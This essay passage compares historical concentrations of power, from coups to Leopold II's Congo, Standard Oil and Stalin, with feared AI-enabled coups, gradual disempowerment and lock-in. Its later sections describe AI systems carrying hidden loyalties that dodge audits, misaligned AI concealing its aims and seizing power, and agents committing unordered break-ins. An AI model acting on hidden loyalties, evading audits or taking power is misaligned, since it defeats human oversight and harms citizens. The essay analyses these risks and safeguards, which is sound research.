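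Suppose an officer gains 2 if he backs the government and it wins, gains 1 if he backs the rebels and they win, and loses 10 if he backs the losing side. He prefers the government, but he will join the rebels if he thinks their chance of winning is above about 52%. If most officers think this way, a tenth of the army can win by convincing the rest that it has already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", and it is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that the army is behind them. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes another tactic from the book, where plotters gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and count on nobody objecting.

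The reverse happened in Moscow in August 1991. Singh argues that the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but that his side convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the coup. The plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain their own troops would disobey.

In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) accepts most of this but thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology and civilians. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the emperor, whom the army considered divine, ordered its defeat. In Turkey in 2016, rebels occupied a major television station and declared victory on air, but President Erdoğan reached the public by phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. The Japanese case is weaker evidence against Singh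 than it seems, because every officer could tell from the emperor's order what the others would do. The Turkish case is a stronger objection, since it suggests that ordinary people can change what soldiers expect.

Winning the army's support also doesn't mean that a country will function. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually returned power to civilians because so much of society was unhappy with its rule.

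A coup only works if everyone hears about it, so a rich person who wants to stay hidden needs somebody else to take power in public. A king can use an association in the same way, and a company can use a subsidiary.

### Leopold II and the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium wanted a colony, but Belgium's government did not. In 1876 he invited explorers and geographers to a conference in Brussels, which founded an International African Association to bring science and "civilisation" to central Africa. Geographical societies in London, Paris and Berlin spread its humanitarian arguments, and Vandersmissen describes the new societies in Antwerp and Brussels as "real propaganda machines" for the king. Leopold then formed a second association with a similar name, which he controlled and used to collect treaties from African chiefs. By 1885 the main powers had recognised its territory as the Congo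 Free State, with Leopold as absolute ruler.

Leopold II never went to the Congo. He relied on a few officials and on the Force Publique, an armed force with European officers and African soldiers. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) explains that its members earned low salaries and depended on commissions for the rubber they delivered. They took hostages, killed people who missed their quotas and cut off hands to prove that they had used their bullets on rebels. One estimate puts the deaths at up to ten million, but the number is very uncertain because no earlier census exists.

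Leopold's rule over the Congo was public, but for many years he succeeded in hiding its purpose and methods. The American historian George Washington Williams visited in 1890 and published an open letter accusing the king of fraud and slavery, but no government acted.

Edmund Morel found evidence that was harder to dismiss. He worked for the Liverpool shipping company that carried the Congo's trade, and became the head of its Congo division, according to the Royal Academy for Overseas Sciences. The Brussels Times' *The men who exposed the horrors of Leopold’s Congo* recounts that in Antwerp he saw ships arrive full of rubber and ivory and leave carrying mostly officers, guns and ammunition. The company's records showed the same pattern. Since almost nothing was going to the Congo to pay for the rubber, Morel concluded that the people collecting it were doing forced labour.

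He left the company in 1901 and campaigned full-time. Missionaries supplied photographs, and the British consul Roger Casement confirmed the abuses in an official report in 1904. In 1908, after ruling the colony for 23 years, Leopold had to hand it over to Belgium, but his staff first spent days burning its records.

Bueno de Mesquita treats Leopold's reign as a natural experiment in selectorate theory, because Leopold ruled two countries at once. In Belgium, where he needed much broader support, he backed public works and a law restricting child labour. In the Congo he paid a few supporters and kept the rest of the money. The comparison is suggestive, but Belgium's coalition was not very large, since only 137,000 of nearly six million people could vote at the start of his reign. The countries also differed in much more than the size of the coalition, and racism is an obvious alternative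 explanation. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Mobutu Sese Seko, a later Congolese dictator who relied on a small coalition, also stole on a huge scale and killed many of his people. This shows that racism wasn't necessary for such a regime, though it may still have made Leopold's more brutal.

### Two companies

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal with help from Indian bankers and one of his own commanders, whom it then made ruler. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal. For several years it left the local ruler formally in office and governed in his name. The company's power was well known, but this arrangement let it collect the taxes without taking full responsibility for governing.

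By the early 1800s the East India Company had about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and it eventually controlled most of the subcontinent directly or through dependent princes. It came much closer to absolute power than any company has since. Its power lasted about a century and depended on the cooperation of its soldiers, Indian lenders and officials, and the British Parliament. Many of the soldiers rebelled in 1857. Britain defeated the rebellion with great violence, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown.

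John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, founded in 1870, is closer to the modern worry about hidden owners. It refined about 90% of American oil by around 1880. It depended on railways for secret discounts, and often on the former owners of refineries it had bought to keep trading under their old names as if they were still competitors. Customers who disliked Standard could then unknowingly buy from a company it owned. Missouri's attorney general showed in court that one such company, Republic Oil, belonged to Standard. In 1882 Standard's owners secretly agreed to place their companies under a group of trustees, and investigators in New York made the agreement public six years later.

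Rockefeller's fortune peaked at about $900 million in 1913. The United States then produced about $39 billion a year, so his fortune equaled 2.3% of annual output, somewhat less than the figure for Musk today. But he was richer relative to the federal government than anyone is now, since it spent only about $715 million that year. Even so, he could not stop the Supreme Court from breaking up Standard Oil into 34 companies in 1911. The company's share of refining had already fallen to about 65% by then, mainly because other companies had grown with new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere.

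Exposure and the courts ended Standard Oil's monopoly, but the breakup made Rockefeller richer, because he kept his shares in the new companies and the shares rose in value. The monopoly had given him power over prices, railways and competitors, but never the right to command anyone outside his companies.

### Zemurray and the Honduran coup

Samuel Zemurray, a New Orleans banana trader, helped replace the government of Honduras. In 1910 the United States was arranging a J.P. Morgan loan to Honduras that would let American agents collect the country's customs duties. Zemurray's company needed cheap imports for its plantations and risked losing its exemptions from those duties. He gave money, guns and a ship to Manuel Bonilla, an exiled former president of Honduras, and to a small group of American mercenaries. Federal agents in New Orleans were watching the men but failed to stop them.

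The rebels captured several ports in early 1911. American naval officers arranged a truce, the president agreed to step down, and Bonilla won the election that followed. He gave Zemurray land and generous tax exemptions.

Of these cases, this one best supports the claim that a wealthy person can secretly buy control of a state. Zemurray needed only a credible president, some experienced fighters and the tolerance of the US Navy. But the state was small and poor, and even there he got favours for his business rather than general control over people's lives. He also needed Bonilla to keep his promises. Bonilla died in 1913, but Zemurray kept his plantations, and in 1929 he sold his company to the larger United Fruit, which he later ran. The fruit companies' influence weakened gradually from 1954, when Honduran workers won recognition for their unions after a long strike and the US government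 sued United Fruit for monopoly.

### Stalin's open rule

Joseph Stalin had much more complete power than any of these wealthy actors, and his power was public. By about 1929 he had defeated his rivals in the Communist Party. Over the next few years the state forced tens of millions of peasants onto collective farms, and millions of people died in the famine that followed. The state also controlled most jobs, all legal newspapers, and where many people could live. In 1937 and 1938 the secret police recorded about 680,000 executions. Nikolai Yezhov led the secret police for nearly all of that time, and Stalin had him shot in 1940.

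The state denied the famine and concealed much of the killing, but Stalin's portrait hung in offices and schools. This publicity helped him rule. Control in Weber's sense requires people to obey commands, and an official who receives an order has to know that it comes from someone others will obey. A hidden actor can give orders through a president or a local prince, but then he also depends on that person. This may be why the hidden actors in these cases mostly got money and favourable laws.

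Stalin still needed the police, the party and the army. A few days after the German invasion of 1941, Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the leadership, went with others to Stalin's country house to ask him to lead the war effort. Mikoyan recalled that Stalin seemed to think they had come to arrest him. They might have been able to remove him, but each would first have had to trust the others, as officers in a coup must.

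### Limits on earlier rulers

All of these people and companies needed subordinates, but their subordinates did not always restrain them. Bueno de Mesquita quotes a missionary's report of a soldier in the Congo who said his superiors would kill him if he didn't bring enough rubber. Some Force Publique soldiers mutinied in the 1890s, but most kept working. De la Boétie had also noticed that some people endure a tyrant's abuse because they can abuse others. A ruler who depends on subordinates has to satisfy or frighten them, but that dependence protects everyone else only if enough subordinates care what happens to other people.

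Subordinates also decide what a ruler learns, and the more they fear him, the less he can rely on their reports. The 1937 Soviet census counted millions fewer people than the leadership expected, partly because of famine deaths. The police arrested the census organisers and shot several of them, which gave later officials reason to report whatever Stalin wanted to hear.

Distance made supervision harder still. A letter from London to Calcutta took about six months in the 18th century, so the East India Company's directors waited about a year for a reply. Meanwhile, their employees got rich through private trade and gifts. By the 1870s a telegram took hours, so slow communication stopped being much of a limit long before AI. It had also partly protected rulers, since news of their abuses travelled just as slowly.

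Rivals limited the companies more than they limited Leopold or Stalin. Standard Oil could buy most refineries in the 1870s, but not every new oil field. Stalin killed or imprisoned nearly everyone who might have replaced him. His remaining rivals were foreign states, and the strongest of them failed to defeat him in war.

Exposure worked only when the people who learned the truth could do something about it. Morel could publish in Britain, where Leopold had no police, and Belgium's parliament could take over the colony. The Welsh journalist Gareth Jones reported the Soviet famine in 1933, but no foreign government could remove Stalin and no Soviet newspaper could print the story.

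Death was the most reliable limit on individual rulers, and the expectation of it could weaken them while they were still alive. Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold and Mobutu lost power once people knew they were terminally ill, because supporters no longer expected future rewards. He gives little evidence for this in Leopold's case, and the international campaign seems a better explanation. Stalin's death in March 1953 had a much clearer effect. Within a month his successors announced an amnesty for more than a million prisoners, though the Communist Party ruled for another 38 years.

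A company can outlive its founders, and the East India Company was ruling India two centuries after it was founded. But it needed Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years. Parliament ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833.

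## Whether AI removes the need for other people's cooperation

Leopold II, Stalin and the East India Company all relied on soldiers and officials who could, in principle, have refused to obey. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this reliance, because a ruler whose machines do the fighting, governing and producing would not need other people's cooperation. Other writers think that ordinary people could lose their influence without a coup, because governments and companies would stop needing their work, taxes and military service.

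### The argument for AI-enabled coups

Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. It estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies, each working day and night. It assumes that a copy would need no more computation than a human brain, but researchers have only a very rough idea of how much computation a brain uses.

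The next assumption is that institutions let this AI do jobs that people do now. Armies and companies would feel pressure to automate because their rivals were doing it, and a war or other emergency could cut testing short. Some leaders might also prefer subordinates who never object. Forethought describes three ways that giving these jobs to AI could help someone seize power.

AI systems could be openly loyal to whoever leads an institution. Suppose a president orders an automated army to close parliament, and the courts declare the order illegal. Human officers might refuse, but the machines might obey if the army's suppliers had trained them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first.

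AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to work for the army or the government while serving someone else. Forethought worries most about hidden loyalties to the leaders of AI companies. If a company's models did most of the work of building its next models, they could pass a loyalty on to those models without any employee knowing.

A few people could also keep the strongest AI for themselves. Companies already use new models internally for months before they release them, and that lead would matter far more if AI had sped up AI research. Anthropic gave an early example of restricted access in 2026, when it judged its model Claude Mythos too good at hacking for general release. It let selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. This was probably sensible, but it let one private company decide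 who could prepare for the new danger.

These advantages reinforce each other. A president with exclusive access to superhuman advice could ask how to get loyal machines into the army, and a company leader could use the strongest AI to hide a loyalty from weaker systems looking for it.

Someone could gain control of military machines through the chain of command, by hacking them or through a hidden loyalty built into them, or could use automated factories to build a private force. Even without military machines, a head of state could use AI for campaigning, surveillance and selective prosecution while gradually removing the checks on their power.

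### Who could attempt one

Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The chief executive in Tegmark's story heads an AI project, but an anonymous investor who works through shell companies holds none of these positions.

Money alone gives this investor little of what the argument requires. He can rent AI agents or download an open-weight model, but so can his opponents, and the best open models trail the best closed ones by months. He can buy shares in an AI company, but owning shares doesn't let him alter its models. He might bribe an employee to build a hidden loyalty to him into those models. Forethought lists senior employees and foreign adversaries among those who might attempt this, though it considers a company's leaders more dangerous. He might also help someone else into power, as Zemurray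 did in Honduras, but an ally who controlled a loyal army or superhuman AI would have little reason to keep sharing power with him.

AI agents could still replace the investor's own staff, which would leave fewer people able to expose his operation. That would help him get rich and influence others, but he would still face police, courts and an army that didn't work for him.

So the most likely candidates are well-known people who would hide how they use AI. Davidson says in Filan's interview that a head of state could concentrate power mostly in public, claiming legal authority at every step. A company leader would have to keep an AI model's loyalty to them secret for years, because someone might invent a better test and run it on a stored copy of the model.

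Davidson thinks the risk is especially large in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, where the ruler starts from a very strong position. For the United States he suggested a 10% chance, but called the figure "very made up", so readers can infer little from it except that he takes the danger seriously. He justified it by assigning about 40% to each of two uncertain steps, which would give 16%, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because there is more than one route.

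### Whether machines could replace enough people

Armies automate slowly, and a partly automated army still contains people who can refuse. By many estimates, drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine by 2025, but human pilots flew nearly all of them, and each side still had hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Davidson also doubts that one AI system would ever run a whole army. He expects hundreds of specialised systems in different kinds of equipment, so a company would find it hard to be sure it secretly controlled them all. Contractors and military security staff, who already worry about foreign spies, would be looking for flaws.

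However, a coup may need only part of the army. Davidson suggests that one could succeed if 10% of the machines were loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Human soldiers usually have to believe that the rebels are winning before they stand aside, but machines that wait for undisputed orders would do so anyway. The argument is less convincing if the other 90% are people, because some of them might fight.

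A ruler would also have to keep the machines running. TSMC alone employs more than 80,000 people to make chips, and its factories depend on equipment and materials from many countries. Large projects have always needed many workers. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. AI will probably reduce the number of workers needed in offices well before it does in power stations. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which mass production could bring below $1, but it accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks.

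Suppose automation cuts the staff who run an army and its supplies from 100,000 people to 1,000. The ruler could pay each of them a hundred times as much from the same budget and watch them much more closely. But each would be harder to replace, and if they are the only people who can maintain the machines, a strike by a few hundred could stop everything. These last workers might have more leverage than most soldiers do today, until machines can do their jobs too. Chip workers would have less leverage during the coup itself, because installed chips keep working for years. They would matter more to a ruler who wanted to stay ahead of other countries.

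AI agents can already do long tasks on computers without close supervision, as the break-ins at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal showed. Nobody had ordered those break-ins, so they are also evidence that agents don't yet obey as reliably as a plotter would want. The break-ins don't show how much paid work agents can finish without help, and they didn't involve repairing machines or holding territory.

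Forecasts of full automation are too uncertain to show whether AI will remove the need for other people's cooperation. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to automate all human tasks by 2047 and all human occupations by 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question greatly affected the answers.

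### Whether the machines would obey

An AI system could refuse an unlawful order, as a soldier can. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave. It says Claude should not help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Its reasoning is that such seizures have always needed many people's help, so if AI does those people's work, Claude should refuse as they could have.

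Following the law is difficult in a constitutional crisis, because people disagree about what the law is. Developers could train AI systems to accept whatever a supreme court decides, but Forethought points out that the judges could then stage a coup themselves. Today, an army would probably ignore a court that claimed the powers of parliament. Many steps towards absolute power are also legal, such as winning an election by a landslide and then changing the rules.

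Filan raises the opposite concern, that AI systems might follow the law too strictly. The United States began with an illegal rebellion against Britain, and an automated British army would presumably have opposed it. Davidson agrees that this is a problem. Today, nobody has to decide in advance whom the army would support if California declared independence, but the designers of an automated army will have to build in some answer, whether or not they realise it.

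A machine might also disobey because it has goals of its own, which AI researchers call misalignment. Filan suggests this should worry plotters, since an AI that can hide its loyalty to a company's leader from everyone else might also be hiding its real aims from him. Davidson replies that the leader could hold back some tests that the AI hadn't learned to pass. A company selling its AI to armies would already have accepted much of this risk. But he concedes that a plotter would need to spread the AI faster than a cautious company would, which makes a mistake more serious.

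The risk of misalignment might therefore deter careful people more than reckless ones. It is also little reassurance to everyone else, because a coup could succeed and the AI could then take power from whoever started it.

A hidden loyalty in an AI model may be difficult to find before it matters. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that outside tests mostly missed a loyalty planted in fairly small models, while checks of the training data did better.

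### Whether rivals could stop it

If several companies have AI of similar quality, they can test one another's systems and help governments defend their networks. Davidson thinks even two independent developers would reduce the danger a lot. An army could let one company's AI control a robot and give the other company's AI the power to switch it off, so a plotter would need both systems. In recent years the leading companies have been only slightly ahead of their rivals, which is good evidence that this protection exists for now.

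It would disappear if one developer pulled far ahead in an intelligence explosion, or if a government merged the leading companies into a single national project. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed national project could be safer than the present situation, in which few rules constrain the companies or the officials who buy from them. But he prefers several regulated projects.

Competition between AI companies protects a country better against those companies than against its own government. Parliament and the courts might have AI advisers as good as the head of state's, and such advice can help opponents see what is happening and organise. But parliament and the courts couldn't install their AI in robots that the government owns, and the head of state would still decide whose software the army used.

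### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that nobody needs to plan. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also can't work without people, so those in charge have to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If AI did the work, this need would disappear. Voters and customers would also lose influence, because they would have less money and less leverage.

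A general strike stops nearly everything in a country where people do 90% of the work, but it is only a nuisance where they do 5%. People likewise have less leverage over a state that depends less on their taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because rulers needed taxes and soldiers from them. They add that governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education for economic reasons, and that this helped both countries become democracies about two generations later.

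Each change could also speed up the next. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that money lobbying against limits on automation, and with fewer limits it can replace more workers. A government that held back on automation might fall behind its rivals.

This process wouldn't necessarily put a few rich people in charge. Companies that let AI systems make the decisions might outcompete companies whose owners insist on understanding each one, so Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to the AI systems. The owners might stay extremely rich on paper while directing very little. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect most people to lose power than to expect any small group to gain it.

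Pensioners complicate this argument. Most don't work or serve in the army, but politicians in many democracies are very careful not to offend them because they vote in large numbers. So votes have some force even when the voters aren't economically useful. The likely reply is that pensioners' votes count because working people staff the courts, police and election offices, and would object if a government ignored the result. If AI did those jobs, a government might be able to stay in power after losing an election. In an established democracy, the gradual process might therefore still need someone to stop respecting elections, which would look much more like a coup. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that elections could instead continue while politicians depend on AI systems to draft the laws and explain them.

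In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios describe a society heading for disaster without serious opposition. They include many processes that worsen the problem and none that slow it. People also react to what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. Fear of replacement could therefore cause major political conflict well before AI can replace most workers.

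The elections of November 2026, in which candidates did well by attacking the technology companies, support this. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider that people may notice and resist, and they expect companies to use their growing wealth against those who do. The timing of resistance then matters a great deal, since it is most effective while workers and soldiers are still hard to replace.

### The comparison with oil states

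In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a country that lives off AI with one that lives off oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One explanation is that a government usually gains from schools, roads and fair courts because they make its citizens more productive, which gives it more to tax. A ruler who gets his money from oil wells can neglect them.

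Researchers could measure the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies and their largest customers, and compare it with oil's share in oil-producing countries. According to The Intelligence Curse, oil provides about 75% of the Saudi government's revenue and 30% of Norway's. In the average OECD country, taxes on all companies provided 11.5% of revenue in 2022. If the AI share grew as large as oil's in Norway or Saudi Arabia, the government would depend much less on its citizens' earnings.

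Oil states have turned out very differently from one another, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and both had been poor countries under long-serving autocrats. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think autocrats share their oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt.

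Norway avoided the curse in another way. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Other research that Drago and Laine cited found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for democracies that are about to get rich from AI. However, Norway's state collects most of the oil profits, while the leading AI companies' profits belong to private shareholders.

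Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil states still need people to guard the wells and run the ministries, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do this work too, and it doesn't run out. With better surveillance and armed drones, a ruler might also have less to fear from the kind of revolt that made Oman's rulers generous. People might still earn money from physical work for a while, but Drago and Laine expect better robots to take it over.

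AI is less dangerous than oil in one respect, because AI companies may struggle to collect easy profits for decades the way oil states do. An AI model can lose most of its price advantage within months of a competitor's release, while an oil well keeps its value whatever other people invent. Owners of chip factories, power plants and land are more like oil states, because competitors can't copy their assets so quickly. But a government could tax whichever of these companies made the money, so falling AI prices wouldn't make the government depend on workers again.

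### Which safeguards exist

Forethought proposes safeguards for both companies and governments. Some AI companies have adopted parts of the plan voluntarily, but little of it is law.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, includes a rule against helping with coups. The constitution covers the company's general-purpose models, but Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anthropic can also rewrite it. For military machines, Forethought recommends stricter limits, such as requiring several officials to approve large operations and giving humans an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. A Pentagon directive, last updated in 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, and it wasn't written to stop the people who give the orders from misusing such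 weapons.

Forethought also hoped that contracts could restrain governments, because a buyer can't change the terms without the supplier's agreement. In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic kept its terms, but the US Department of War could turn to other suppliers. A restriction in one company's contract therefore has little effect unless other companies insist on it too or a law requires it.

The same dispute shows a drawback of having several AI suppliers, which is that a government can more easily replace a company that refuses its requests. The Pentagon signed AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. Forethought recommends using several suppliers so that no single company could control an army through a hidden loyalty.

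Audits for hidden loyalties are still mostly a subject of research. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for deception and willingness to help with misuse, and published the results. This was a useful precedent, but they tested the models without the access to training data and code that Forethought wants auditors to have. Companies have a commercial reason to refuse that access, since both contain trade secrets.

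Developers also still choose whether to share access to their strongest AI, as the release of Claude Mythos showed. Forethought doesn't want every ability made public, because terrorists could use some of them. It suggests sharing abilities such as political strategy widely, giving hacking abilities first to people who defend critical systems, and letting several branches of government oversee military research. It most opposes giving access to only one person or group.

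A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought still thinks they would help, because many people who would take power if it were easy would not plan for years to get it. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to support the safeguards, since none of them can be sure that a rival won't seize power.

Whistleblower protection has made the most legal progress. California's law already covers some employees of large AI developers. But a company whose AI agents do nearly all the work has few employees to protect. Forethought therefore suggests that AI systems should alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup.

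## Whether the risk is distinctive

The danger may be partly new and partly old, like the safeguards against it. For example, an AI system that reported a planned coup would be a new kind of safeguard, but it might work by alerting much older ones, such as courts and journalists.

A risk can be distinctive in three senses. It is new in kind if it involves something that could not happen before, such as a ruler whose entire army and civil service are machines. It is greater in degree if a familiar process reaches more people or moves faster. It needs different remedies if the tools that worked against earlier versions would fail against it. A risk can be distinctive in one sense and not in others. Most online fraud, for example, is not new in kind because it relies on tricks older than computers, but it needs different remedies because banks need software to catch it.

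The easiest case to make is that this risk needs different remedies. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists ways to prevent an AI-enabled coup, including audits for secret loyalties, protection against tampering with training data, and limits on surveillance. Limits on surveillance would have made sense under Stalin too, but nobody needed to audit a model for secret loyalties before AI could hold important jobs. An anonymous investor who buys influence through shell companies is a more ordinary problem, and ownership registers and tax inspectors are still the obvious tools against him.

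### Earlier absolute power and the feared AI case

| | Earlier rulers and companies | Feared AI case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | A country or an empire | Most of the world | Degree |
| Concealment | Rule mostly public, with some methods and owners hidden for years | Control hidden inside companies and AI systems that people use every day | Degree |
| Need for cooperation | Many soldiers, officials and suppliers | A handful of people, or none | Kind, if machines can do all the essential work |
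| Speed | Years to decades | Perhaps months | Degree |
| Duration | One lifetime for a person, longer for a party, dynasty or company | No natural end | Possibly kind |

The gap in reach is very large. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and that Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, has revenue equal to about 0.6% of world output. That figure overstates Walmart's size, because its revenue includes the cost of goods that other companies made.

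A difference in speed could matter more than it seems to, because people and institutions wouldn't speed up with the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the past century's changes squeezed into a decade, so that the Manhattan Project takes three months and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. It compares the effect on decisions to living through the century at its normal pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Morel's campaign against Leopold II took about seven years. At ten times the pace, seven years would bring seventy years' worth of new technology, and the campaigners might still be collecting photographs after the outcome was settled.

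Whether machines could replace human cooperation depends mostly on how capable and obedient they become. How long a ruler's power would last is a separate question, because even with perfectly loyal machines he could die, lose a war or quarrel with his partners.

### The case for lock-in

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life, have not lasted longer. Nazi Germany fell after twelve years because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over.

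Caplan wrote on the economics website Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian state lasts if each new set of leaders believes in it. But while freer countries exist, the state must either let its future leaders learn about them or fall behind, and what those leaders learn may weaken their belief. Mikhail Gorbachev, for instance, had travelled in Western Europe and Canada before he led the Soviet Union. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that solves the problem of succession, and about moves towards a world government, which would leave no freer country to learn from.

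He estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He called this estimate guesswork. He repeated the passage on Econlib (2008). In the chapter, he lowered the figure to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never fell, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained.

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do, would remove the usual causes of a regime's collapse. A regime could perfectly preserve a detailed description of its goals and build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The paper claims that this would be feasible, not that it is likely, and assumes that AI systems can be made to reliably pursue the goals that developers choose.

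*What is lock-in?* collects several definitions of lock-in, some stricter than others. Under a strict one, which it attributes to Riedel, a single agency makes the world's highest-level decisions and its values never change. A looser one requires only that some feature of the world will very probably last for a very long time.

How long a regime lasts depends on its yearly risk of collapse. If that risk is always 1%, the regime has a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk has to be about 0.07%, and for a million years, about 0.00007%. To last that long, a regime has to remove nearly every cause of collapse, including the rare ones.

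### Succession

Digital copying could remove some of these causes. Suppose a regime stores its goals in ten places, each with a 1% chance of losing its copy in any year, and replaces lost copies every January. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could also save one perfectly loyal AI model and constantly replace its workforce with fresh copies, so that no later generation could become disloyal.

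But the losses may not be independent. A security hole in a program affects every computer that runs it, and a workforce of identical AI systems would share every weakness. If a flaw had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of disabling all the copies, the regime would have only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, no matter how many copies it kept.

People can also interpret preserved instructions in different ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a stored AI model with constitutions and scriptures, which have helped institutions survive because people can copy them unchanged. Yet the US Supreme Court read the same constitutional amendment as allowing racial segregation in 1896 and as forbidding it in schools in 1954. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could store a mind instead of a text, such as an AI that could judge new cases as the founder would, and restart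 it from the saved version if its views began to drift.

Someone would still have to decide which changes were drift and which were better judgement. Founders also change their minds, so they may want to keep the power to edit the instructions. Unless they give up that power, and with it the ability to correct their own mistakes, whoever inherits it becomes an ordinary successor, with all the problems Caplan described.

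### Rivals and revolts

80,000 Hours points out that a single world power would face no external threats, which are what ended Nazi Germany. But it would be difficult for the leading country to become the only power, because rivals could copy its technology or threaten it with nuclear weapons before it succeeded.

A regime might not need to rule the world to last, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two countries could build a treaty into their automated armies so firmly that it would bind them even if both came to regret it. Each country would need to be sure that the other's machines contained the commitment, and a country that regretted the treaty would have a strong reason to look for a way around it. 80,000 Hours adds that a state might use threats to make others recognise its regime forever.

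North Korea shows that a harsh regime can survive without advanced AI, even next to a much freer and richer country. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice. This weakens both the claim that rivals reliably bring such states down and the claim that only AI could solve the problem of succession. But North Korea relies heavily on trade with China, and two successions don't show that a regime could last a thousand years.

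People under a fully automated regime would have little chance of overthrowing it, since they would have no work to withhold. AI might also find dissenters before they could organise, by searching surveillance footage and perhaps by detecting lies.

Still, revolts can come from within the ruling group. Within four months of Stalin's death, his successors arrested Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, and had him shot that December. Five people who shared control of the machines might turn on each other in the same way. A sole ruler would avoid that danger, but the regime would depend on one person's health and judgement.

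People can hand many decisions to machines and later take them back. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost every realistic way of regaining influence. They think each step, from handing over authority to losing the means of recovering it, needs its own evidence.

A regime with loyal machines and no strong rivals could plausibly outlast its founder, perhaps by centuries. That would be long enough to make the worry about permanent power serious. The claim that such a regime could last millions of years is much weaker, because it requires a yearly risk of collapse so low that nobody could check it in advance. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* uses a simplified calculation to put the probability of stable totalitarianism below 1%. Extreme power concentration could be more likely than that, since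 it also includes rulers who leave people comfortable and mostly alone.

### The view that the risk is new in kind

80,000 Hours and Forethought think advanced AI would break a historical pattern. The printing press helped shift power from the church to city merchants, and factories shifted it from landowners to capitalists. In each case the newly powerful still needed other people, but a ruler with advanced AI might not.

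Very small groups have seized governments before. 80,000 Hours cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) that took 60 soldiers and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten. But those soldiers couldn't govern a country by themselves, because that has always taken a large staff. What would be new, therefore, is mainly a small group running a country after a coup without that staff.

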